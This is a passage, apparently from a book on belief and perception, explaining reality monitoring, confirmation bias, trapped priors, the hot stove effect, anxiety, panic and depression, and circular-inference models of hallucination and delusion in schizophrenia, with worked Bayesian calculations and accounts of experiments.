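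Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided that problem in 1998 by using events they controlled. Participants performed some simple actions in the laboratory, such as breaking a toothpick, and only heard about others. In a later session they imagined some of the actions, up to five times each. The more often they had imagined an action they had never performed, the more likely they were to say they had performed it. Each imagined performance seems to have left a trace that some participants later mistook for a memory of performing the action.

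### Telling imagination from perception

Psychologists call the ability to tell memories of perceived events from memories of imagined ones *reality monitoring*. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people do this by judging the memory's content. Memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sensations, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. So people infer a memory's source afterwards from these clues, because they have no reliable stored record of it. Repeated imagining can therefore mislead them by adding the kind of detail that normally indicates a real event.

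*The Generative Adversarial Brain* explains that the same difficulty arises while people are looking at something, where psychologists speak of *reality testing*. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) traces the difficulty to how imagination works. Imagining how to turn a couch to fit it through a door is useful only if the imagined couch behaves like a real one. There is good evidence that the brain reuses its perceptual systems to imagine, which avoids the waste of keeping a separate copy of everything it has learned about how objects look and move. It then has to work out whether activity in those systems comes from the eyes or from imagination.

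In a 1910 experiment, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All of them mistook the pictures for their own imagination. This suggests that people discount whatever they intended to imagine. Later attempts to repeat the experiment found weaker effects and eventually the opposite, perhaps because they used many trials per person, and participants who learn that real pictures may appear start looking for them.

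Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore gave each of their 272 online participants only one critical trial. The participants imagined a pattern of stripes while watching flickering visual noise. On the last trial, without warning, faint real stripes gradually appeared, either at the angle the person was imagining or at right angles to it. When the angles matched, 41 per cent said afterwards that something real had been there, compared with 25 per cent when they did not. If people discounted what they intended to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, those who saw matching stripes should have reported something real less often than the others.

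Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds the imagined and seen signals together and judges the total real if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faint stripes have a strength of 4, imagined stripes have a strength of 3, and the threshold is 6. Neither signal would pass alone, but together they reach 7. A filter can subtract the information that two estimates share if the amount is known, but on this account the brain can't subtract the imagined part because it has only the total.

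The theory also predicts that people who judge the stripes real will report more vivid imagery, and they did. They might have been describing the real stripes by mistake, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and showed no stripes at all. Those who wrongly said that something had been there again reported more vivid imagery, with an average rating of 2.8 against 2.29 for the others. This comparison is weaker than the one between angles because the researchers did not control how vividly anyone imagined. In both experiments the stripes were also barely visible or absent, so the results do not imply that people often mistake imagined objects for real ones in everyday life.

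Vividness can only partly explain how people tell imagination from reality. *Imagery*, a 2026 review, points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and that they can often move an image around at will, which they cannot do with real things. But Dijkstra and colleagues note that some images arrive uninvited and that people also direct their attention at will when they look at real things, so control is an imperfect clue too. People also cannot rely on feeling unsure when they are wrong, according to the title of Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

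### Unclear evidence read to fit

Most beliefs concern things that people do not see directly, so they have to interpret evidence. If a pupil gives an unclear answer in an exam, a teacher who knows that the pupil usually understands the subject can reasonably give the answer the benefit of the doubt. But if the teacher later cites the resulting grade as further evidence that the pupil is good, the teacher has counted the first opinion twice. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes this mistake as one source of *confirmatory bias*, the tendency to misread evidence as supporting what one already believes.

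They also retell a story from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it with his own theory without having seen the child. Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted the earlier cases in the same way.

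In the best-known experiment on this bias, in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment the same mixed set of studies on whether the death penalty deters crime. The supporters reported becoming more favourable to it, and the opponents less favourable. Scott Plous later found the same pattern with nuclear technology. After reading identical accounts of two accidents or near-accidents, 54 per cent of supporters became more supportive and 7 per cent less, while 45 per cent of opponents became more opposed and 7 per cent less.

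Rabin and Schrag report an objection to such experiments: the two groups may already have differed in how they interpret evidence, so their current beliefs may not have caused their views to diverge. A 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross avoids this problem because the researchers created the difference in belief themselves. Seventy undergraduates watched a video of a nine-year-old girl playing that suggested she came from either a well-off home or a poor one. Half then estimated her reading level. Before doing so, the other half watched a second video, the same for everyone, in which she answered questions with mixed success.

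| Background suggested by the first video | Estimated reading grade without the second video | Estimated reading grade after the second video |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Poor | 3.90 | 3.71 |

The gap grew from 0.39 to 0.96 of a school grade, although the second video gave both groups the same information. The first gap might reflect a sensible guess based on statistics about schools, but its growth is harder to defend.

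*First Impression Bias* reports that even professional stock analysts make optimistic earnings forecasts for a firm if they started following it after an especially good year, and pessimistic ones if they started after a bad year. Negative first impressions had larger and longer-lasting effects. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found in an experiment on choosing financial advisers that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a theory in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

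### How a misreader can stay wrong for ever

Rabin and Schrag worked out the long-run effects of this bias. In their model, a person starts by considering two hypotheses equally likely and then receives independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. The person updates by Bayes' rule but misreads a signal with probability q whenever it contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour. They always read agreeing signals correctly and do not know they have the bias.

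Suppose signals are right 60 per cent of the time. Each one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a person who reads them correctly will eventually become almost certain of the truth. Now suppose the person has come to favour the false hypothesis. Of the next 100 signals, about 60 contradict it and 40 support it. If the person misreads one in six of the 60, they perceive 50 signals on each side, and their belief has no tendency to move. If they misread one in four, they perceive 55 signals for the falsehood and 45 against, so the evidence makes them surer of it. In general, a person can stay wrong for ever when:

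q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

This does not always happen, because early signals may happen to lead the person to the truth, where the same bias keeps them. Rabin and Schrag calculate the probability that a person who starts with even odds ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis after an unlimited number of signals:

| Contrary signals misread | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 67% of the time | Signals right 75% of the time |
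|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 75% | 38% | 31% | 22% |

Clear signals therefore protect people from lasting error better than numerous ones do. When signals are right 90 per cent of the time, a person has to misread more than 44 per cent of the contrary ones to be at risk. Initial confidence in the falsehood greatly increases the risk. With signals that are right 60 per cent of the time, a person who misreads half of the contrary ones and begins 60 per cent confident of the falsehood has a 72 per cent chance of never giving it up.

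The model also implies that an observer should treat a biased person as overconfident on average, because some of the support they remember was contrary evidence they misread. But someone who has only recently changed their mind is likely to be underconfident, since they reached the new view while misreading evidence for it. If the bias is severe, mixed evidence can favour the hypothesis the person thinks less likely. Suppose signals are right 75 per cent of the time and the person misreads 95 per cent of contrary ones. After perceiving four signals for a hypothesis and three against, they give it odds of 3 to 1, while the correct odds are 0.63 to 1. The supporting signals after the first add little evidence, because the person would probably have perceived support anyway, whereas the contrary signals they perceived are likely to be real. Such a mixed record is rare with a bias that strong,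 and the person still favours the right hypothesis more often than the wrong one.

The rain agent became certain without any signals, whereas this person goes wrong despite continuing to receive good ones. Rabin and Schrag assume in their model that people are as likely to misread a contrary signal when they barely favour a hypothesis as when they are almost certain of it. They admit that this is unrealistic, but they expect the same general pattern without this assumption. They also expect it in people who overlook contrary signals instead of misreading them.

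### Trapped priors

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has proposed that some beliefs become *trapped priors*, which no ordinary amount of evidence can shift. His main example is a phobia of dogs. Perception combines sensory information with expectation, so a person who is terrified of dogs may experience a calm one as threatening. If the person then counts that experience as another bad encounter, meeting a friendly dog strengthens the fear.

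Under Bayes' rule, a strong prior can make friendly evidence count for little, but it cannot turn it into hostile evidence. The trap therefore needs a further mistake, which may be the one Roxanne made with her fuel gauge when she recorded a probable conclusion as a fact.

Suppose a person's beliefs about dogs have the weight of ten past encounters, nine with dangerous dogs and one with a safe dog. The person meets a dog that wags its tail, which safe dogs do three times as often as dangerous ones. The chance that this dog is dangerous falls from 90 to 75 per cent. The person should therefore count it as three-quarters of a dangerous dog, which lowers the share of dogs they believe to be dangerous from 90 to 88.6 per cent. If they instead count it as a full dangerous dog because it is probably dangerous, the tally becomes ten out of eleven and the share rises to 90.9 per cent.

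After a hundred tail-wagging dogs, the person's tally is 109 dangerous dogs out of 110. Suppose safe dogs gently lick the person's hand twenty times as often as dangerous dogs do. At the start, a lick would have lowered the chance of danger to 31 per cent, and the person would have judged the dog probably safe. Now it lowers the chance only to 84 per cent. Someone who began with a tally of seven dangerous dogs out of ten would have judged the first tail-wagger probably safe and become less afraid with every dog.

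This shows that a prior can become trapped, but there is little evidence that real ones do. Alexander relies on the capital punishment experiment, in which students reported how their own views had changed. Rabin and Schrag mention a later study with more mixed results. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock have since run three survey experiments, partly on capital punishment, and found no sign that people moved away from evidence they disagreed with. Alexander also argues that locking a person with a dog phobia in a room with a dog makes the fear worse. But confronting people with what they fear often reduces the fear quickly if a therapist guides them. In 1989 Lars-Göran Öst reported that 18 of 20 patients with specific phobias had improved greatly or recovered after one session of about two hours. His study had no comparison group, but later controlled trials also found benefits.

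Alexander concedes that he cannot explain why friendly dogs do not weaken the fear at least slightly, and he suspects that overwhelming evidence would free most trapped priors. On present evidence, people often give unwelcome information too little weight, but they seldom shift their beliefs in the opposite direction.

### The hot stove effect

People can also keep a false belief while interpreting all their evidence correctly, if the belief determines what evidence they collect. Mark Twain described a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on a hot one, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the *hot stove effect* after this cat. They suggested that people and organisations may seem averse to risk and change because of how they learn rather than their character.

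Suppose half of all restaurants are good and half are bad. A good restaurant serves a good meal 75 per cent of the time, and a bad one 25 per cent of the time. A diner eats once at each new restaurant, returns only after a good meal, and keeps returning until the quality is clear. The diner will return to a bad restaurant that served a good first meal and learn that it is bad, but will never return to a good restaurant that served a bad first meal. The diner therefore continues to underrate a quarter of the good restaurants, but does not continue to overrate any of the bad ones.

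Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect can occur without complete avoidance. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another, and an animal that searches for one plant will come across others. In his example, a person tries something twice, with results that follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above zero, the person tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The expected average of all the person's results is then −0.141, and the average is below zero for 58.7 per cent of people.

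The bias arises because later results dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more bring the expected overall average to 1/6. If they average −1, one more brings it only to −2/3. The bias grows as results become more variable, reaching −0.705 at a standard deviation of 5. So if two options are equally good on average, the riskier one will tend to look worse, as Denrell and March would expect. The bias reverses for someone who checks further after bad news, such as a patient who repeats only alarming test results and so catches false alarms but misses false reassurances.

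Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are right on average, as conservation of expected evidence requires, but that most of them can still end up with estimates that are too low. In the restaurant example, the diner drops half of the restaurants after one bad meal at each and correctly gives each a 25 per cent chance of being good. Of the other half, three quarters prove good and one quarter bad. The average belief is still 50 per cent, but the diner ends with a lower opinion of 62.5 per cent of restaurants than at the start. The diner has made no error and knows that the evidence against the abandoned restaurants is weak, but will make one if they later forget that each verdict rests on a single meal.

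The mechanism has direct experimental support. Denrell cites Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning, who used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who refuses to trust a stranger never finds out that the stranger would have been honest. In one of their experiments, people watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust them with money. Those who learned how every stranger had behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the ones they had trusted. Denrell also cites field data on the risks executives take, and an argument that bad online reviews last longer than good ones because they deter buyers who might have written better ones.

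### Avoidance and exposure therapy

Anxious avoidance fits the same pattern. A person who once fainted in a supermarket and now avoids supermarkets cannot find out that the fainting was a one-off. Likewise, the artificial agents collected no data from squares they had undervalued. The hot stove effect explains why such a fear lasts, but not why some people develop it after fainting and others don't. Avoidance can also be sensible, since it would be dangerous to test a belief that a bridge is unsafe by repeatedly walking across it.

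In exposure therapy, the patient deliberately enters the feared situation. Suppose a patient is 90 per cent sure that they faint on 80 per cent of long supermarket visits, and the alternative is that they faint on 5 per cent. A visit without fainting has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, for the first hypothesis over the second. One such visit lowers the patient's confidence in the first hypothesis to 65 per cent, two lower it to 29 per cent and three to 8 per cent.

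The visit has to test the patient's prediction. A patient who goes in but grips the trolley, stays near the exit and leaves at the first sign of dizziness may conclude that these precautions, which therapists call *safety behaviours*, prevented the faint. Not fainting is then equally likely under both theories, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the patient remains 90 per cent sure. Many therapists ask the patient to predict what will happen, give up the precautions and compare the result with the prediction. The program in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* graded its own predictions in much the same way.

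Exposure therapy has strong support from controlled trials, but the calculation doesn't account for the fact that fear often returns after successful treatment, especially in a new place or after a long gap. Michelle Craske and other researchers conclude that exposure teaches a new expectation that competes with the old one rather than erasing it. They therefore recommend practising in varied settings and aiming for results that surprise the patient, instead of just waiting for the fear to fade.

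### Panic

A lack of evidence does not easily explain why people with panic disorder believe, during each new attack, that they are dying. Many of them have survived hundreds of attacks, which is a great deal of evidence that the attacks are harmless. If each one had a 10 per cent chance of killing them, the probability of surviving 200 would be less than one in a billion.

The psychologist David Clark proposed an explanation of panic attacks in 1986. A person notices a harmless sensation, such as a skipped heartbeat, and reads it as a sign of a heart attack. This is frightening, and fear makes the heart beat faster, which seems to confirm the danger. The person really does observe a faster heartbeat, but their own forecast caused it. Someone who expects to be afraid also becomes afraid, so that forecast comes true, but the forecast of a heart attack remains false.

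A simple calculation, which is not part of Clark's theory, shows why the interpretation matters so much. Suppose a skipped heartbeat causes 10 points of fear, and each point of fear produces sensations that cause a further g points. The total is:

10 + 10g + 10g² + … = 10 / (1 − g)

The fear reaches 20 points when g is 0.5 and 100 points when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the fear grows until something else stops it. Learning that a racing heart is a normal effect of fear lowers a patient's g without any physical change to the heart.

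Experiments support parts of this account. In 1988 Anke Ehlers and colleagues let people hear what they believed was their own heartbeat, then sped up the sound. People with panic disorder became more anxious than others did. Paul Salkovskis argued that patients count each of the 200 attacks as a narrow escape because they credit their survival to having sat down, taken a pill or left the room. In a small experiment, his patients lost more of their fearful beliefs when they dropped these safety behaviours during exposure than when they kept them, but later studies have had mixed results. Critics of Clark's theory point out that some attacks begin during sleep and that some patients recall no thought of disaster.

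Alexander extends the idea to other emotions in *Going Loopy*, a blog post that he labels "Wild speculation". He suggests that people can become anxious about being anxious, and that naming a problem may lengthen the loop. He says that after a roommate called him very sensitive to noise, he began to expect noise to distract him, worried about it and found it much harder to bear. He offers no data, and two readers with social anxiety replied that they do not experience such loops. He also links the loops to the brain chemical serotonin, though he admits that the known effects of drugs count against this link. The post is a useful source of hypotheses, but Clark's theory is the one that researchers have tested.

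### Good news in depression

Cognitive therapists since Aaron Beck have described how people with depression explain away good news, dismissing a compliment as politeness or a success as luck. Suppose a woman's colleagues praise good work 80 per cent of the time and poor work 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise criticise it. Praise has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of her being good at her job, and criticism a ratio of 1/4. If she starts at even odds and receives eight compliments and two criticisms, the odds should rise to about 4,000 to 1. If she gives every compliment a ratio of 1 but takes the criticisms at full weight, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6 per cent.

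Her reasoning breaks conservation of expected evidence. If her colleagues praise good and poor work equally often, they must also criticise good and poor work equally often, so their criticism is no more informative than their praise. She could consistently ignore both and stay at even odds. By discounting only the praise, she lets her opinion of herself fall but never rise. The judges who took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of witchcraft made the same mistake.

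Experiments partly support this description. Tobias Kube and colleagues gave people unexpectedly good results on an unfamiliar test, and reported that people with depression held on to their low expectations more than healthy people did. In another kind of experiment, people estimate their risk of misfortunes such as illness and then learn the average risk. Christoph Korn and colleagues found in 2014 that healthy people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, while people with depression did not. This suggests that depression removes a bias towards good news but does not necessarily add one against it. Other researchers have argued that the method can make even people who update correctly appear optimistically biased, so the comparison with healthy people needs care.

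Depression also leaves people with fewer good experiences to learn from. Someone who expects to enjoy nothing turns down invitations and so misses evenings that might have gone well. In *behavioural activation*, an established treatment for depression, patients plan such activities and often record how much they enjoyed each one. The record helps because patients may discount a pleasant evening by the following week, but they can still read what they wrote that night.

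## Circular inference, hallucination and delusion

A *hallucination* is a perception without an external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. A *delusion* is a false belief held with great certainty despite strong evidence against it. Many people with schizophrenia, a severe disorder that affects about one person in a hundred, have both. The people in the last section avoided or misread signals from the world. In *Circular inferences in schizophrenia*, Jardri and Denève (2013) proposed a more literal loop, in which the brain's own messages return to where they started and the brain treats them as new information.

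### How inhibition stops an echo

In this model, the brain has layers that pass sensory evidence up and expectations down. Most long-range connections in the brain are excitatory (activity at one end increases activity at the other), so a message sent up tends to produce an echo coming down. Inhibitory cells normally cancel the echo, but it gets through if inhibition is too weak. This cancellation does the same job as Pearl's rule for networks, under which a node's message to a neighbor excludes whatever came from that neighbor.

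In a *descending loop*, an expectation travels down, comes back up, and counts as fresh sensory evidence. In an *ascending loop*, sensory evidence travels up, raises an expectation, and comes back down as if it were prior knowledge.

*Confirmation Bias is explained by Descending Loops in the Cortical Hierarchy* (Bouttier, Deneve and Jardri, 2019) represents the fault by one number, α, which sets how much of an incoming message leaks into the reply. In the earlier example, nodes A and B have separate evidence with likelihood ratios of 3 and 2. B follows Pearl's rule when α is 0 and replies with its whole belief when α is 1. When α is 0.5, B replies with about 3.5, and A's odds reach 10.4 instead of the correct 6.

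A simpler version of the model suits experiments. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds then becomes adding. If a person fully trusts both sources of information:

echo = a_p × prior + a_s × evidence

belief = (prior + echo) + (evidence + echo)

Here a_p is the strength of the descending loops and a_s that of the ascending loops. When both are zero, the second line is Bayes' rule. The echo appears twice because it enters both streams, so a loop of strength 1 counts its source three times.

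Suppose a fisherman has caught a red fish in one of two lakes. He prefers the right lake by 70 to 30, but the left lake has more red fish, by 60 to 40. The prior odds that the fish came from the right lake are 2.33, and the likelihood ratio from its color is 0.67.

| Loops | Odds of the right lake | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 × 0.67 = 1.56 | 61% |
| Descending, strength 1 | 2.33³ × 0.67 = 8.47 | 89% |
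| Ascending, strength 1 | 2.33 × 0.67³ = 0.69 | 41% |
| Both, strength 1 | 2.33³ × 0.67³ = 3.76 | 79% |

The full model also allows for partial trust, on a scale from 0.5 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). A source that someone trusts at 0.8 can multiply the odds by at most 0.8/0.2, or 4, however strong it seems. If both sources have a trust of 0.8, the final odds can't exceed 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. Loops then push a person's confidence to this limit on slight evidence, but not beyond it.

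### The fisherman experiment

Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, gave this problem to 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people of similar age, gender and education. Each participant did 240 trials. In each trial, two baskets appeared for one second, and their relative size indicated which lake the fisherman preferred. Then the baskets disappeared and two lakes appeared, each with 50 red and black fish in opposite proportions. Participants answered by clicking on a scale that ran from certainty about the left lake to certainty about the right.

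A person who follows Bayes' rule adds the two log odds, so when the fish evidence rises by one unit, the answer does too, giving a slope of 1. Partial trust in the evidence gives a slope below 1. The patients' answers had a slope above 1, which suggests that they counted the same fish more than once. Their confidence changed sharply when one lake had only slightly more red fish than the other, and they were more confident overall. Yet when all the red fish were in one lake, which settles the question, the baskets still influenced the patients but not the healthy participants.

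Jardri and colleagues compared three models using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Plain Bayes scored 8,464, Bayes with partial trust 5,293, and circular inference 1,220. Circular inference also fitted the healthy group best, though by a smaller margin.

In the fitted model, patients had much stronger ascending loops than healthy people, but about equally strong descending loops. Patients also gave the baskets less weight. They may have forgotten the baskets, since people with poorer working memory also gave them less weight. Memory was not related to the strength of either loop.

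Among the patients, ascending loops correlated with *positive symptoms*, which include hallucinations and delusions, at 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.61 for delusions alone and 0.47 for hallucinations alone. Descending loops correlated with *negative symptoms*, such as emotional withdrawal and lack of spontaneity, at 0.51. Disorganised thinking correlated with both types of loop.

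These figures are imprecise. In a group of this size, an observed correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.7, and the team tested many symptoms. But a later study with a different task also found stronger ascending loops in 35 patients than in 40 healthy people, and again linked these loops to delusions (summarised in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits or autism*, Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues, 2021).

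### Why the wrong loop went with delusions

An agent that counts its forecast as an observation has a descending loop. Descending loops were not associated with hallucinations and delusions, even though counting forecasts as observations would lead one to expect that.

A calculation that is not in the 2017 paper makes the result less puzzling by showing how each loop affects an unlikely idea. Suppose a man gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that his neighbours are spying on him, then overhears a remark that is twice as probable if they are. The odds should rise to 2 to 1,000. A descending loop of strength 1 counts his prior three times and lowers the odds to 2 to a billion, because it strengthens whatever he already believes, including that he is not being watched. An ascending loop of strength 5 counts the remark eleven times, which multiplies the odds by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The odds are then about 2 to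 1, so he thinks his neighbours are probably spying on him.

So a descending loop can entrench a strange belief but cannot easily start one, while an ascending loop can start one from a coincidence. The ascending loop is still a feedback loop, because the brain treats its own conclusion from the remark as independent knowledge when it comes back. But this loop begins with a real observation, as in the example of the diner who got back their own restaurant rating, whereas the rain agent began with none.

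Research on visual illusions gives some support to the ascending account. Many illusions depend on expectations about how scenes usually look, so someone who overcounts sensory evidence should be harder to fool. *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* (Notredame, Pins and colleagues, 2014) lists 24 studies that found reduced susceptibility in schizophrenia or in related states, such as cannabis intoxication, and 7 that found no change, an increase or a mixture. In one of the earliest studies, a high-contrast ring distorted healthy people's judgement of the patch inside it, while 15 patients judged the patch more accurately. Inattention or low motivation would have made them less accurate.

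*Hallucinations Under Psychedelics and in the Schizophrenia Spectrum* explains that, in theory, ascending loops should produce hallucinations in a single sense, such as voices, while descending loops should produce experiences that mix several senses, like those caused by some psychedelic drugs. According to the paper, the link between descending loops and multisensory experiences still lacks experimental support.

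### Loops in healthy people

*Circular inference in bistable perception* (Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues, 2020) tested whether healthy people's answers also fit a circular model, which would suggest that mild circularity may be part of normal perception. Fifty-five volunteers watched a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people see sometimes from above and sometimes from below, though usually from above. They reported what they saw about every 1.5 seconds. The researchers varied the sensory evidence by adding faint or stronger shading, and varied expectations by telling some volunteers, truly or falsely, which view most people see.

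Both changes influenced what people saw, but the effect of the shading depended on the instructions. Under Bayes' rule, the two effects should have added together. A circular model predicted the pattern well, with no more adjustable numbers than the version of Bayes' rule that allows partial trust. In this model, expectation influences how people interpret the ambiguous drawing, and that interpretation then supports the expectation. This descending loop may explain why people see one definite cube at a time when the evidence for both views is nearly equal. The team fitted the model to group averages, so the result is weak evidence about any one viewer.

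Bouttier and colleagues worked out what a descending loop does when evidence arrives piece by piece. In the simplest form of their model, a belief's log odds are multiplied between observations by:

k = (2w_p − 1) × (1 + α × (2w_s − 1)²)

where w_p and w_s are the person's trust in the prior and in the senses. With w_p at 0.8, w_s at 0.9 and no loop, k is 0.6, so old evidence fades and the latest counts most. With α at 2, k is 1.37, and a belief grows between observations without any new evidence. (The rain agent, which squares its odds each round, has a k of 2.) They also proved that, in their model, people show confirmation bias if and only if they have descending loops.

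A test with ketamine was inconclusive. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that can cause hallucinations and may shift the brain's balance towards excitation. Eighteen healthy volunteers did a similar task on a low dose and on a placebo. The researchers expected stronger descending loops on ketamine, but their fitting method could not separate a stronger loop from a poorer memory. The combined number k was lower on ketamine, not higher.

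Researchers have found weakened inhibition in autism too, so it provided a stricter test of the role of inhibition. Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues gave the fisherman task online to 176 people, 21 of whom reported an autism diagnosis. They found no relationship between autistic traits and either loop. The data were eight to nine times more probable if there was no relationship than if there was one. Few participants had very strong autistic traits, and nobody verified the diagnoses. Still, the result suggests that weak inhibition alone does not produce the patients' pattern, which may depend on where in the brain inhibition fails.

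Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues also raise the problem that some people doing the task may ignore the exact sizes of the baskets and note only which is larger. They would then answer confidently even when the difference was slight, and fitting the model to their answers would suggest overcounting although no message had gone round a loop. The fits therefore show that people behave as if they count evidence repeatedly, but not that messages go round a loop in the brain.

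### Expectations that produce a sound

According to a rival account, people hallucinate because they give their expectations too much weight. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian Conditioning-Induced Hallucinations Result from Overweighting of Perceptual Priors*, tested this on 59 people, divided into four groups by whether they heard voices and whether they had sought psychiatric treatment.

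*Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the procedure, in which participants see a checkerboard while a faint tone plays in noise, and press a button to say whether they heard the tone. The task has 12 blocks of 30 trials. The tone's volume is set so that each person would detect it 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Some trials have no tone, and these become more frequent as the task goes on. Everyone confidently reported some tones that had not played, but people who hear voices reported them much more often, whether or not they had sought treatment.

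Suppose the checkerboard has come to signal a 75 per cent chance of a tone, and the sensory input on a silent trial is half as likely if a tone was played as if none was. The listener should then lower the estimated chance of a tone to 60 per cent. A listener who counts the expectation twice would instead raise it to 82 per cent. A descending loop would have this effect, but so would giving the expectation double weight from the start, without any loop, so the two are hard to tell apart with this task.

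The finding has held up fairly well. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, cite several studies in which people who hallucinate in everyday life were more susceptible to the effect and usually relied more on their expectations. In their own preregistered study, 447 people learned to expect tones with pictures of spiders or flowers, and those more prone to hallucinations relied more on prior beliefs. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations*, which used spoken words, found weak evidence for the opposite relationship.

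People may also press the button because they are willing to say yes, rather than because they heard a sound. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* discusses an older experiment in which people whose jobs supposedly depended on the task reported more false perceptions, and notes that the pressure may have changed only what they reported. However, Martin and colleagues point out that falsely perceived tones activate brain regions that respond to real ones.

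Heavy reliance on priors may matter for delusions too. Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019), in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, asked patients to work out which of two hidden urns a series of beads came from. Those with more severe delusions relied more on beliefs they had formed early in the series. This fits a descending loop better than an ascending one, which conflicts with the 2017 result. However, the task with the fisherman's baskets and fish calls for a single judgement, while the beads task allows an early opinion to influence how people take in later evidence. A person could overcount a first coincidence and then defend the conclusion, but neither study followed patients long enough to see whether that happens.

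### Errors that seem to matter

Fletcher and Frith (2009), in *Perceiving is believing*, traced both hallucinations and delusions to a disturbance in how the brain learns from *prediction errors*, the gaps between what it forecasts and what it observes, rather than to too much weight on expectations. The moored boat shows one way this learning could go wrong. If the filter treats its instrument as far more accurate than it is, with a noise variance of 0.1 instead of 4, its gain rises from 0.5 to 0.98 and its estimate follows every random jump in the readings. A person whose brain made the same mistake would find trivial events, such as a stranger's cough, surprising and important, and might adopt a strange belief because it explains them.

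In 2007, Philip Corlett and colleagues reported supporting evidence from brain scans. In people in the early stages of psychosis, activity in a region of the right frontal lobe differed less between surprising and expected events, and this disturbance was greater in those with more severe delusions. The theory explains how delusions begin better than why they last. A filter with a gain of 0.98 would almost entirely replace its estimate at the next reading, whereas delusions can survive years of contrary evidence. Corlett has suggested that each new surprise brings the delusion to mind as an explanation, which strengthens it like a habit.

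This account involves no echo. The errors come from real input, and the fault lies in how much weight they receive.

### Marking one's own movements

The brain has a form of source tagging for its own actions. When it sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy of the command (the *efference copy*) to areas that predict what the movement will feel like. Those areas subtract the prediction from the incoming sensory signal. This is why the room seems to stay still when people move their eyes but to jump when they gently press the side of one eyeball. It is also why people can't easily tickle themselves.

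Some people with schizophrenia have *delusions of control*, in which they feel their arm move and believe that someone else is moving it. Chris Frith proposed that the brain fails to predict the sensation of their own movement, so the sensation isn't marked as self-produced and seems to come from outside. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Frith and colleagues tested this in 2000 with touches to the palm. Healthy people found a touch less intense when they produced it themselves, but patients who heard voices or felt controlled by others found both kinds of touch about equally intense. In 2005 Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues asked people to press on their own finger with the same force a machine had just applied. Healthy people pressed too hard because their own push felt weaker to them than it was, while patients with schizophrenia matched the force more accurately.

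These experiments give good evidence that the subtraction is weaker in some patients. They do not explain why a patient blames a particular agent, such as a government or a neighbour, instead of concluding that something is wrong with the arm.

### An agent that believes its own decisions

*Everything is connected* (Adams, Vincent and colleagues, 2022) models delusions as the result of an agent trusting its own actions too much as evidence. The simulated agent plays 250 rounds of a card game. In each round, an adviser recommends a blue or a green card, and the agent decides whether to trust the adviser, picks a card and learns whether its choice was correct. An honest adviser is right about 90 per cent of the time.

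In the agent's world model, unusually, deciding to distrust the adviser makes the adviser untrustworthy. Each decision also adds to a tally that makes the same decision more likely next time, whatever the result. The agent therefore treats its own suspicion as evidence about the adviser, much as the player in the prize-and-frog game treated its choice of box as evidence of where the prize was.

In one set of runs, the adviser misled the agent for 125 rounds and then became honest. An agent that treated its feedback as 90 per cent reliable developed a habit of distrust but still judged the adviser correctly after the change. An agent that treated its feedback as 75 per cent reliable was wrong about the adviser in 41 per cent of all rounds, though seldom with much certainty. Adams and colleagues then also gave this agent a mildly negative mood, which made it expect to feel agitated and therefore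 to distrust. It stayed almost certain that the adviser was lying through 125 mostly honest rounds. An agent that treated its feedback as only 60 per cent reliable, but could not form habits, made no such errors.

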